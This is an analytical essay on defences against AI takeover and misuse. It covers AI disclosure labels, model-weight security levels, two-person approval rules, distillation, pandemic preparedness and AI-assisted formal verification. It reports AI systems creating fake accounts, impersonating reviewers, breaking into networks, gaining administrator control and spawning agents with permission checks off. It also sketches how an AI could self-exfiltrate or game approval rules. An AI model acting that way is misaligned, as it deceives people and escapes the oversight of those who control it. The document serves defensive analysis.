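Neither of the two label experiments involved a conversation, where AI persuades best. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking to an AI was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a message from one. A label might work better in a conversation because it would remind people throughout that they were arguing with a machine, or it might work less well because people would get used to the label.

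### What happens to everything without a label

Labels can also make people trust unlabelled content more. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, first demonstrated this with fact-checkers' warnings. They showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, half the false headlines carried a tag saying fact-checkers disputed them. These participants believed the tagged headlines slightly less than a control group did, and the untagged ones slightly more.

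A second experiment, with 1,568 people, used a bold "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. Without any stamps, participants would consider sharing 30 percent of false headlines. With stamps, they would consider sharing 16 percent of the stamped false headlines and 36 percent of the unstamped ones. When the researchers also stamped verified headlines "TRUE", the increase for unstamped headlines became a slight decrease, because people could see that nobody had checked the unstamped ones.

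Pennycook and his co-authors show that a perfectly rational reader would make the same inference, and a similar calculation works for AI labels. Suppose that a share a of all messages come from AI, that a share c of those carry a label, and that human messages never do. The chance that an unlabelled message comes from an AI is then

a(1 − c) / (1 − ac)

If half of all messages come from AI and four-fifths of those are labelled, the chance that an unlabelled message came from AI is 17 percent, compared with 50 percent if there were no labels. Readers are therefore right to trust the average unlabelled message more. But a hostile AI leaves its messages unlabelled, so the labels that honest developers apply help it pass for a person.

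Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this directly with AI labels. They showed 12 Instagram-style posts, six with AI images, to 877 Germans and asked whether the events had really happened. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label. Labelling reduced belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.057.

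Both effects matter for the total. Let w be the fall in belief for labelled items, s the rise for unlabelled ones, and c the share of misleading items that carry a label. Labels reduce average belief in misleading items only if

c > s / (w + s)

| Experiment | Change for marked items | Change for unmarked items | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, "Disputed" tag (belief, 0 to 1) | −0.032 | +0.011 | 26% |
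| Pennycook and colleagues, "FALSE" stamp (sharing of false headlines, points) | −13.7 | +6.4 | 32% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, AI labels (belief, standard deviations) | −0.27 | +0.057 | 17% |

These thresholds are rough, since s probably changes with c, but they are low enough for a widely obeyed law to exceed. The balance is worse if the unlabelled items are the most dangerous ones, as they would be if they came from a hostile AI. But the harm might be smaller than the table suggests. In the German study, the rise in belief was clearest for genuine photographs, where it is a benefit. The rise for unlabelled AI images was about half as large and could have been due to chance, though the study was too small to be conclusive.

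Readers also tend to treat an AI label as a sign of whether the claim is true, although it only describes how the content was made. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge posts that combined true or false claims with AI-made or human-made images. People correctly rejected 84.9 percent of false claims with AI images when the images were labelled and 82.1 percent when they were not. But people who saw labels were worse at recognising true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true from false than people who saw no labels.

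*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* similarly reports that, in a sample of 11,044 people, participants believed true posts less when the images carried AI labels. But *It Works When It Works* describes two experiments in which people learned from labels where political images came from, yet the labels didn't change whether they believed the images.

### Weaker persuaders or better-prepared listeners

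A developer could make a persuasive AI less persuasive instead of labelling it. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested one way to do this by limiting the AI to messages of about 50 words and making it wait about a minute and a half before each reply, roughly matching the debaters' length and pace. The AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 30 percent, which is more than a label is likely to achieve. It was still as persuasive as elite debaters who had spent eight hours with a coaching tool.

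The limit also made the AI less useful. People's ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, because the AI made 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. A model trained to persuade less might well lose something similar, since giving people relevant facts is a good way both to inform them and to change their minds. It could also lose the ability to talk people out of false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Costello and others have since shown that AI can also talk people into such theories.

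Training a model to be accurate would reduce its usefulness less, but would not make it much less persuasive. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to use fabricated information did not make it significantly more persuasive. An AI with bad aims could therefore be very persuasive using true but carefully selected facts.

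Propagandists can also easily avoid any such limit by moving to a model without one. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as the much larger commercial model GPT-4o by generating at least 12 possible replies at each turn and using a second model to pick the most convincing. A propagandist can do the same. A developer worried about its own model can still benefit from a speed limit, because the limit is imposed from outside and does not depend on the model's goals. The limit makes most sense for AIs that advise people with unusual power, though 50 well-chosen words a day could still influence an official over a year.

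Another option is to warn people about manipulation before they encounter it. Pennycook and colleagues cite several studies in which explicit warnings weakened the effect of misinformation. But warnings can also reduce trust in true information. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe two studies in which warnings about deepfakes made people more sceptical of both real and fake videos, and an experiment in which three strategies against misinformation also made people more suspicious of authentic information. In their own study, people already tended to reject true claims more readily than they accepted false ones, so making them more suspicious would not obviously have helped.

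A warning's effect may also fade. If a 14-minute argument loses most of its effect within ten months, there is little reason to expect a short warning to last longer, and an AI adviser could wait until the warning wore off. General distrust could help a manipulative AI, because people who doubt everything may also dismiss evidence that the AI is misleading them.

### What labels cost and what they are good for

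Labels make AI content slightly less useful, because people believe accurate information less when it is labelled. Disclosure also puts honest writers and companies at a competitive disadvantage to those who keep quiet. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, even when their audience already suspected it. The EU's rules reduce this unfairness by covering everyone who sells there, but only if the authorities can catch those who omit the marks.

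Incomplete labelling may be the worst arrangement for honest users. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study of Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Participants trusted a profile less when told that an AI had written it, but only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Most of the internet is now such a mix. People also mistake human work for AI work, and AI work for human work. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed news articles to 2,870 UK adults and found that many took a genuine agency photograph for an AI image. Believing this reduced their demand for the outlet's newsletter and their opinion of its quality by about 10 percentage points. Labels did little to correct such mistakes.

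Displaced effort is harder to judge. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the EU amended the AI Act in July, postponing its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 but leaving the substance of the transparency duties unchanged. The amendment was meant to simplify the law, so it doesn't show that labelling crowded out the other rules. Still, it would be a loss if politicians treated labels as their answer to AI persuasion and stopped looking for a better one. Their false security might matter more than the small effect on readers.

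The best case for labels is that people may have a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine, just as they may want to know who paid for an advertisement. Three-quarters of the participants in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues wanted AI labels on real social media. Marking is also cheap for a large developer, which can build it once and spread the expense over millions of users. If people value this knowledge for its own sake, labels could well be worth doing even if they don't make arguments less persuasive.

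Hidden marks also make AI-made content traceable. Some watermarks identify the model that produced an item, so a platform could discover that hundreds of seemingly independent accounts all use the same model. Investigators could use the marks to gather an AI adviser's memos from many offices and check them together for a slant. Neither use depends on how readers react to a label, but both require someone to run the detector and a mark that survives copying and editing.

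### Persuasion, force and how easily people give way

A label offers little protection in the most likely version of a persuasion-led takeover. An official who has used an AI adviser for years already knows that it is an AI, so he learns nothing from a label. An AI that poses as a person will leave the label out. In UK AISI's July tests, Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software developer, and a duty to disclose would not have stopped it. A watermark built into the system that generates its text might have exposed it, if the model couldn't switch the watermark off and the comments were long enough for a detector to work.

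How much a label helps also depends on how persuadable people are. Let P be the largest shift in opinion that an AI can produce in a particular person, T the shift it needs, and d the share of its effect that a label removes. The label changes the outcome only if

(1 − d)P < T ≤ P

For example, P could be 15.9 points, the estimate for the most persuasive AI in 2025, and d could be 18 percent, the highest value comfortably consistent with the Gallegos result. The label would then matter only if the AI needed a shift of between 13.0 and 15.9 points. An AI that approached thousands of officials would find some for whom the required shift was in that range, and the label would protect them.

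If people prove harder to persuade than expected, most attempts will fail even without labels, and the remaining reason for labels is people's right to know when AI made a message. Strict limits on persuasive models would then do more harm than good, because they would block useful conversations while preventing very little persuasion. If people prove easier to persuade, labels will fail in most cases and may leave officials overconfident. It would be easier to justify speed limits for AI advisers and rules requiring several people to approve a dangerous action, although an AI might persuade all of them.

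In a hard-power takeover, AI labels would be almost useless, because an AI breaking into a network has no reason to label its messages. Records of origin could help a little if people used them to sign genuine messages instead of marking artificial ones. A soldier or bank clerk could then refuse any order without a valid signature. As with the "TRUE" stamps in Pennycook's experiment, a missing mark would no longer reassure anyone. But a signature proves only that someone had the right key. OpenAI's agents obtained passwords and keys when they broke into Hugging Face, and an AI that stole an officer's signing key could make a false order look more trustworthy than an unsigned one.

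## Securing model weights against theft

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't screen requests or switch it off. Preventing such theft also protects a company's most expensive property, which makes weight security a strong candidate for a no-regret defence.

### What a thief gets

The weights are the product of everything a developer spends on computing, data and research. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training the most powerful models now costs billions, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). A thief pays only to run the finished model, and RAND put that cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024.

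A stolen copy of a model, like an escaped one, runs without the developer's classifiers. It is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can undo that training. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity, who calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" for this reason.

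A stolen copy of the weights is worth less than the company that made it. The thief needs a lot of chips to run it for many users, and may lack the software and working methods that get the best out of it. The copy also goes out of date as newer models appear.

### Five levels of protection

RAND's 2024 report listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. It also defined five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

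| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
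| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connections, eight independent layers |

Limiting the rate of outgoing data makes model weights harder to steal because the files are so large. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file takes 23 days to transfer, which gives the security team time to notice. A chatbot's answer is only a few kilobytes, so it still goes through at once. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

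The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but not on the top ones. Some believed that SL3 would stop everybody, while others believed that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Where the leading developers stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the claim, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. OpenAI responded that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection.

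The rating fits what Anthropic has published. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights. These controls protect against most criminals and corporate spies. Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3. RAND's similarly named SL3 is meant to cover insiders, but ASL-3 does not cover employees who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. It also does not cover state hackers with new methods of attack. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said in its next report that no leading developer could yet keep such hackers out.

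SL3 seems to be within reach. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks it down into 262 controls that a company could introduce over six to 12 months. SL5 will take much longer. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of the requirements, with advice from security staff at both companies. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They aim for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

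### Who benefits

A company that protects its weights keeps the advantage it paid for, even if no AI ever becomes dangerous. If that were the only benefit, companies could decide for themselves how much security to buy. But a theft can also harm people outside the company, for example if the thief uses the model to attack a hospital.

Let q be the reduction in the chance of theft, V the developer's own loss from a theft, H the harm to everyone else, and K the full cost of the security. The developer profits if

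qV > K

while society as a whole benefits if

q(V + H) > K

Suppose, using invented figures, that reaching SL3 costs $100 million and reduces the chance of theft by 10 percentage points, and that a criminal who sold the model would cost the developer $2 billion. The developer would spend $100 million to avoid an expected loss of $200 million. Now suppose that SL5 costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of theft by a foreign state by 10 percentage points. A spy agency that used the model secretly would take few of the developer's customers, so the theft might cost the developer only $500 million. The developer would then spend $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. Society would still benefit if the theft would do more than $9.5 billion of harm to others.

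The private case for security may therefore be weakest against the most capable thieves. It would be stronger if the agency passed the weights to one of the developer's competitors. Preventing ordinary crime would also count as a side benefit. But if only a catastrophe could bring H up to $9.5 billion, SL5 is not worth doing for its side benefits alone.

Companies have already done much of the cheaper work. According to its press release, RAND named seven priorities in 2024, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems. It judged that a company could introduce all seven within a year, although none was yet common. By May 2025, Anthropic was limiting outgoing data and requiring two people's authorisation. This progress supports the claim that basic security pays for itself, and it means the recommendation is most useful for the SL3 measures that companies have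 not yet adopted.

### The price of stronger security

Anthropic made security a company-wide priority from early April 2026, which gives some idea of how much other work a security effort can displace. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Some researchers also switched from training models to safeguards and security. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer.

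If those engineers each spent three months on the work and cost $1 million a year, which is a guess, their time cost under $40 million. That is little for a company that spends billions, though it leaves out the delayed products and research. The effort displaced very little safety work, since most of the people involved had been building products.

RAND expected SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or impractical. Under the SL5 draft, staff could run only tested and signed code on the machines that hold the weights. Each set of machines would have to be in a single building, and large transfers between buildings would have to travel on physical disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these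 restrictions might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

Safety research would suffer too. Outsiders can test a model's behaviour through an ordinary connection, but studying its inner workings requires access to the weights. This work typically proceeds by trial and error, which is much slower when somebody has to test and sign every piece of code. SL5 would also require unvetted visitors to have an escort at all times. Independent evaluators could still work on the developer's premises, and Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has backed giving them access to companies' internal systems. But a student or a small nonprofit would find working on-site much harder than downloading a model.

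Strong security can also concentrate power. If governments made SL5 compulsory, few companies could afford the buildings and staff. Thiergart and colleagues suspect that private vetting may not be good enough, in which case developers would depend on a government to clear their employees. Todd, who wants companies to tighten their security, also warns that a single leading AI project could gain undue power and would leave no backup if it went wrong. Partial security that stops criminals but not spies might mean that only the developer and the world's strongest intelligence agencies have the model.

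### Copying without stealing

A rival can get some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of doing this. China rejects such accusations.

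A company could spend heavily on guarding its weights and still sell much of their value through paid access, because a rival can train its own model on the outputs, a method called distillation. Collecting those outputs can be very cheap. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and they make a real difference to the copy's dangerous abilities. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, 10,000 transcripts would cost $10,000 if each were 20,000 tokens long, a length assumed here for illustration. The rival would still have to train its own model, which would not match the original in everything.

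Developers can ban suspicious accounts, but rivals also buy logs of other people's conversations, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports. Anthropic therefore makes the transcripts less useful for training. Its models show only a summary of their reasoning, and on Fable 5 a smaller model also shortens much of the text written between actions. Models that Anthropic trained on the altered transcripts gained clearly less ability in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic says these defences are not yet very robust against deliberate attempts to get around them. They also make the models less useful to honest customers and outside safety researchers, who see less of how the model reached its answer.

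Blocking distillation could make theft more common. Anthropic expects that as it blocks other ways of obtaining its models' abilities, stealing the weights will become relatively more attractive. A developer that improves only its defences against distillation, or only its weight security, may therefore gain less than it expects.

Some misuse requires neither theft nor distillation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. Nobody took any weights, but for about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block biological requests.

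### How many months security buys

Rivals also catch up through their own research. If they would match a model in m months without stealing it, even perfect security keeps its abilities from them for at most m months. A more realistic estimate has to include the chance of a theft and when it happens. Let p be the chance of theft without the extra security and p′ the chance with it, and suppose that a theft would happen t months after the model is finished. The expected delay is then

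(p − p′)(m − t)

If m is six months, a theft would happen after two months, and security reduces the chance of it from 50 to 20 percent, the expected delay is 1.2 months. If the same security slowed the developer's research by 10 percent, the developer would lose 0.6 months of progress over those six months, so its lead over a rival working at full speed would grow by only 0.6 months.

An m of six is realistic for hacking, where open-weight models were about six months behind in October 2026. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers the open-weight GLM-5.3 comparable to its Mythos models. Mythos Preview had come out only that April. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, securing the older model's weights has little benefit.

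The value of the delay depends on how people use it. Defenders could spend the 1.2 months fixing flaws that the new model had found, and governments could use the time to prepare. If the developer used it only to build a more dangerous model, the public might gain nothing. A developer that thinks its lead is safe may also postpone defensive work until a rival has caught up.

A thief could use a model that can do AI research to develop the next model faster. Preventing the theft could therefore delay later models too, and the total benefit could exceed m months. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for developers approaching this capability. The developer's private benefit would also be much larger, because a foreign state that stole the model might overtake the company. So SL5 could become worth doing anyway for such a company, even though it is too expensive for most models today.

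### When the model is the thief

Weight security also helps against a hard-power takeover, because an AI that tried to copy itself to outside servers would face many of the same barriers as a human thief. A recall is more useful when fewer copies have escaped. Thiergart and colleagues treat a hostile model as a kind of insider and expect defences against spies to cover much of the problem, but their first draft includes no measures specifically for hostile models.

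An AI has some advantages over a human insider. It may already be running on the machines that hold its weights, and OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster in July. An administrator can switch off a software limit on outgoing data, which is a good reason to build the limit into the hardware, as RAND recommends at SL4. A hardware limit would not stop an AI that takes over from inside the company.

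In a persuasion-led takeover, the AI may not need to escape. An AI adviser that officials trust already has customers, computing power and a legitimate connection to the outside world, so most weight security would not affect it. The main exception is requiring several people to approve sensitive actions, which can help against both kinds of takeover.

### Approval by several people

Under a two-person rule, an employee can't take sensitive actions, such as copying the weights or changing a security setting, until a second employee approves. The system can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone. An employee who has been bribed or deceived then can't take these actions without help.

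The arithmetic is encouraging if the approvers judge independently. Suppose that an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting any one person to approve a dangerous request. With two approvers the chance falls to 1 percent, and with three to 0.1 percent. But one AI system might advise all of them. Let p be the chance of misleading each person separately, k the number of approvers, and c the chance that the shared adviser sways everyone at once. The chance that the request gets through is

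c + (1 − c)p^k

If there is a 5 percent chance that all approvers fail together, two approvers leave a 6 percent chance of failure and three leave 5.1 percent. Adding more cannot bring it below 5 percent. Having one approver check the original evidence without the AI's summary would help more, although that takes longer and requires someone who still understands the work well enough to do it.

An attacker can also look for employees who are easy to persuade. If 50 employees can approve a request, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being persuadable, there is a 97 percent chance that at least two are. With ten employees, the chance is 26 percent. An AI that talks to the whole staff every day could find out which ones to ask. This is a good argument for keeping the access list short and having the system choose the second approver at random.

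Thiergart and colleagues base their two-person rule on a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. NIST suggests rotating the duty so that approvers have less chance to collude. It also warns organisations to consider what happens when safety requires an immediate response. An AI could exploit an exception for emergencies by inventing one. One solution is to let a single person stop a system but require two to start it or open a connection. A mistaken stop can be expensive, but it is usually easier to reverse than a leak.

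Requiring a second approval gives little protection if one attacker controls both accounts, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it posed as an independent reviewer in UK AISI's tests. Physical security keys make this harder, because the attacker also needs the key that each employee carries. They don't help if the attacker has taken over the approval software, or if an employee misunderstands a request and approves it with their own key.

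People also approve things too easily. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. A second approver who receives dozens of routine requests a day may be just as careless. The rule therefore works best when limited to a few rare and dangerous actions, which also reduces the time lost to approvals.

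An approval rule covers only the actions that pass through it. ai.rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive computing cluster. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the deletion was probably a mistake, but can't be certain because no monitor was recording the agents. It learned of these agents only because of the damage.

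## Pandemic defences and safer software

Filters, recalls, sandboxes and weight security each act on a particular AI model. They do nothing about a model that its developer has given away, or one from a company that ignores the rules. Another approach is to make society harder to harm, whichever AI people build. A good respirator filters out a virus whether it came from a bat or a laboratory, and fixing a flaw in a program protects it from anyone who would have exploited that flaw. These measures also help against ordinary disease and crime, so they have perhaps the best claim to be worth doing even if the danger from AI turns out to be small.

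### Reducing harm without changing the AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach adaptation. It describes a chain in which a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, and someone uses it dangerously, causing an initial harm that leads to wider damage. Filters and weight security affect what developers create and how it spreads. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and tries to reduce dangerous use, initial harm and wider damage.

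One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving him access to secret files. The company can *avoid* some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find. It can *defend* against others by training staff and letting very few people open the files. It can prepare a *remedy* for theft by planting false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer can't trust what he gets.

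If N is the number of attacks, h the chance that each succeeds and D the damage from a success, then

expected damage = N × h × D

Halving all three reduces the damage to an eighth, so several modest measures can achieve a lot together, as long as no single trick defeats them all.

Bernardi and his co-authors argue that restrictions on AI become less practical as training gets cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions also block good uses, whereas adaptation leaves the model as useful as before. But they do not claim that any particular measure is worth its cost.

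Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour resilience for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse, for instance by increasing inequality, if AI turned out to be a normal technology. This argument about regret supports measures that would also be useful in the normal case.

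In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to change more slowly. They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They therefore want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected.

The case for these defences is strongest if powerful models spread widely and their effects take years to arrive, because people would then get around restrictions and defenders would have time to prepare. The case is weaker if one model becomes far more capable than all the others within months, because nobody can refit a country's buildings that quickly and restricting a single model would be easier than restricting hundreds.

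### How the pandemic defences work

Infected people shed a virus's genetic material into the sewers, often before they see a doctor. Laboratories can test wastewater for a known virus, or sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for something unfamiliar that is becoming more common. If infections double every three days, noticing an outbreak nine days earlier means facing an eighth as many cases. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine. Detecting a new virus by sequencing everything is harder, because the virus makes up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage.

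Protective equipment works even against an unidentified virus. An N95 respirator filters out at least 95 percent of test particles, and a reusable rubber one can last for months, so a country could store one for each essential worker. Such a stockpile has little value in normal years. *N95 Respirators vs Medical Masks for Preventing Influenza Among Health Care Personnel* (Radonovich et al., 2019) found that 8.2 percent of staff who wore N95s caught influenza in a season, compared with 7.2 percent of those who wore medical masks, a difference that could easily be chance.

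Cleaner indoor air could help every winter. Ventilation dilutes a virus, filters remove it and ultraviolet lamps inactivate it. Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a hospital ward in Lima to guinea pigs. Tuberculosis infected 35 percent of the animals breathing untreated air and 9.5 percent of those breathing air from the ward while ultraviolet lamps were on. The evidence in people is weaker. Brainard and colleagues (2023) reviewed studies of air filters and ultraviolet lamps and found no strong evidence that they reduce respiratory infections in everyday settings. People spend time in many buildings, so treating the air in one may not be enough.

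The first covid vaccine took about 11 months to get from a published genetic sequence to authorisation. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to reduce this to 100 days by developing and testing prototypes for whole families of viruses in advance. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated that a covid vaccine in 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths. That result depends on trials succeeding on the shorter schedule, which prototypes make more likely but can't guarantee.

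### Counting only natural disease

*The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020) puts the pandemic's cost to the United States at $16 trillion, about half of it from death and ill health. Respiratory pandemics on this scale have struck twice since 1918, or roughly once every 50 years, so the expected loss is about $320 billion a year. In 2021 the White House proposed a programme of vaccines, monitoring, protective equipment and other preparations that would cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, or at most $9.3 billion a year. The programme would cover its cost if it reduced the expected loss by about 3%.

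The programme pays for itself if it prevents 2.9 percent of the expected loss, not counting any benefit from preventing an attack by an AI or a terrorist. Less favourable assumptions raise that percentage considerably.

| Assumptions | Expected loss per year | Share the programme must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| One pandemic in 50 years, costing $16 trillion | $320 billion | 2.9% |
| One in 100 years, costing $8 trillion | $80 billion | 12% |
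| As above, with a one-in-four chance that the programme is still in working order | $80 billion | 47% of the loss when it works |

The third case would probably reverse the verdict, because it requires a programme to prevent almost half the damage of a pandemic, and few could. That reduction also has to be on top of what governments would achieve with emergency spending once a pandemic began. Such spending achieved a lot in 2020, especially on vaccines.

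Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022) made a more careful estimate for vaccines worldwide in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*. Spending $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterwards would create enough capacity to vaccinate 70 percent of the world within six months. They calculated a net benefit of more than $400 billion from the historical record of pandemics, without counting any benefit related to AI. Fast vaccines therefore comfortably pass the "worth doing anyway" test if governments maintain the factories.

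It is harder to tell whether cleaner air is no-regret. The UK's National Engineering Policy Centre estimated in 2022 that seasonal illnesses like influenza cost the country as much as £8 billion a year. If cleaner air prevented a tenth of that, it would be worth £800 million a year before counting any pandemic. That fraction is a guess, which the trials reviewed by Brainard and colleagues don't yet support. Installing equipment first in hospitals and nursing homes, where infections do most harm, would be a cheaper way to find out how much cleaner air helps.

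### Project Glasswing

The defenders who got Anthropic's first Mythos model in April 2026 were partners in Project Glasswing, an effort to find flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic says they have found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A flaw remains a risk until someone repairs it, though, and partners such as Microsoft and Cisco don't publish how many they have repaired in their own products.

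Outsiders can follow only the flaws that Anthropic found in open-source software, and they disagree about the repair rate. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 findings with 217 repairs, a rate of 0.6 percent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this against Anthropic's figures and found that most of the findings had never reached the volunteers and staff who maintain the software. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them, and maintainers had released repairs for 629, or 12 percent, which is a fairer measure of the repair rate but still low. Both critics have a stake in the matter, since VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and Cornelißen runs a smaller search service of his own.

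Checking the findings takes the most time. Outside firms had reviewed only about 17 percent of them and judged 94.2 percent of those valid, but the 94.2 percent includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to repair. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by early November. He confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and found that the other 19 described no vulnerability.

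Anthropic's Claude models also seem to overrate how dangerous flaws are. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. If the partners' count were inflated to the same degree, about 5,600 of the 10,000 flaws would still be serious. The partners know their own products, so their ratings may be less inflated.

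Even a thorough search misses some bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known bugs, each of which makes a program break one of its own rules. Mythos 5 found 11 from the source code alone, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the program was supposed to follow. The newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 from the code alone, but the newer models probably remembered some of the older bugs from training. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised. The results suggest that AI is much better at finding violations of a stated rule than at guessing what a program is meant to do.

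### Proving that a program can't crash

A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of software flaws, while testing finds them one at a time. Developers often test software by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of random inputs to see if it crashes. This can't show that untried inputs are safe. In formal verification, someone writes down exactly what the program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the program always does it.

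This used to take too much work for most software. Verifying the core of the seL4 operating system, for example, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that many programs share. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). People don't need to read them all, which would be impossible, because a small, trusted checker rejects any invalid proof. As Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains, this means the AI's mistakes along the way don't matter.

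The result is narrower than one might expect from the number of libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 small test programs built from the libraries. Each program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume one thread of execution and a simplified model of Linux on RISC-V, a type of chip that few phones or servers use. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. Claude repaired some bugs along the way, and those repairs can help users on any chip.

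Google DeepMind researchers used AI agents to verify the encryption code of the messaging app Signal as compiled for Arm chips, which most phones use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents wrote more than six million lines and flagged about 1 percent of the codebase for people to check.

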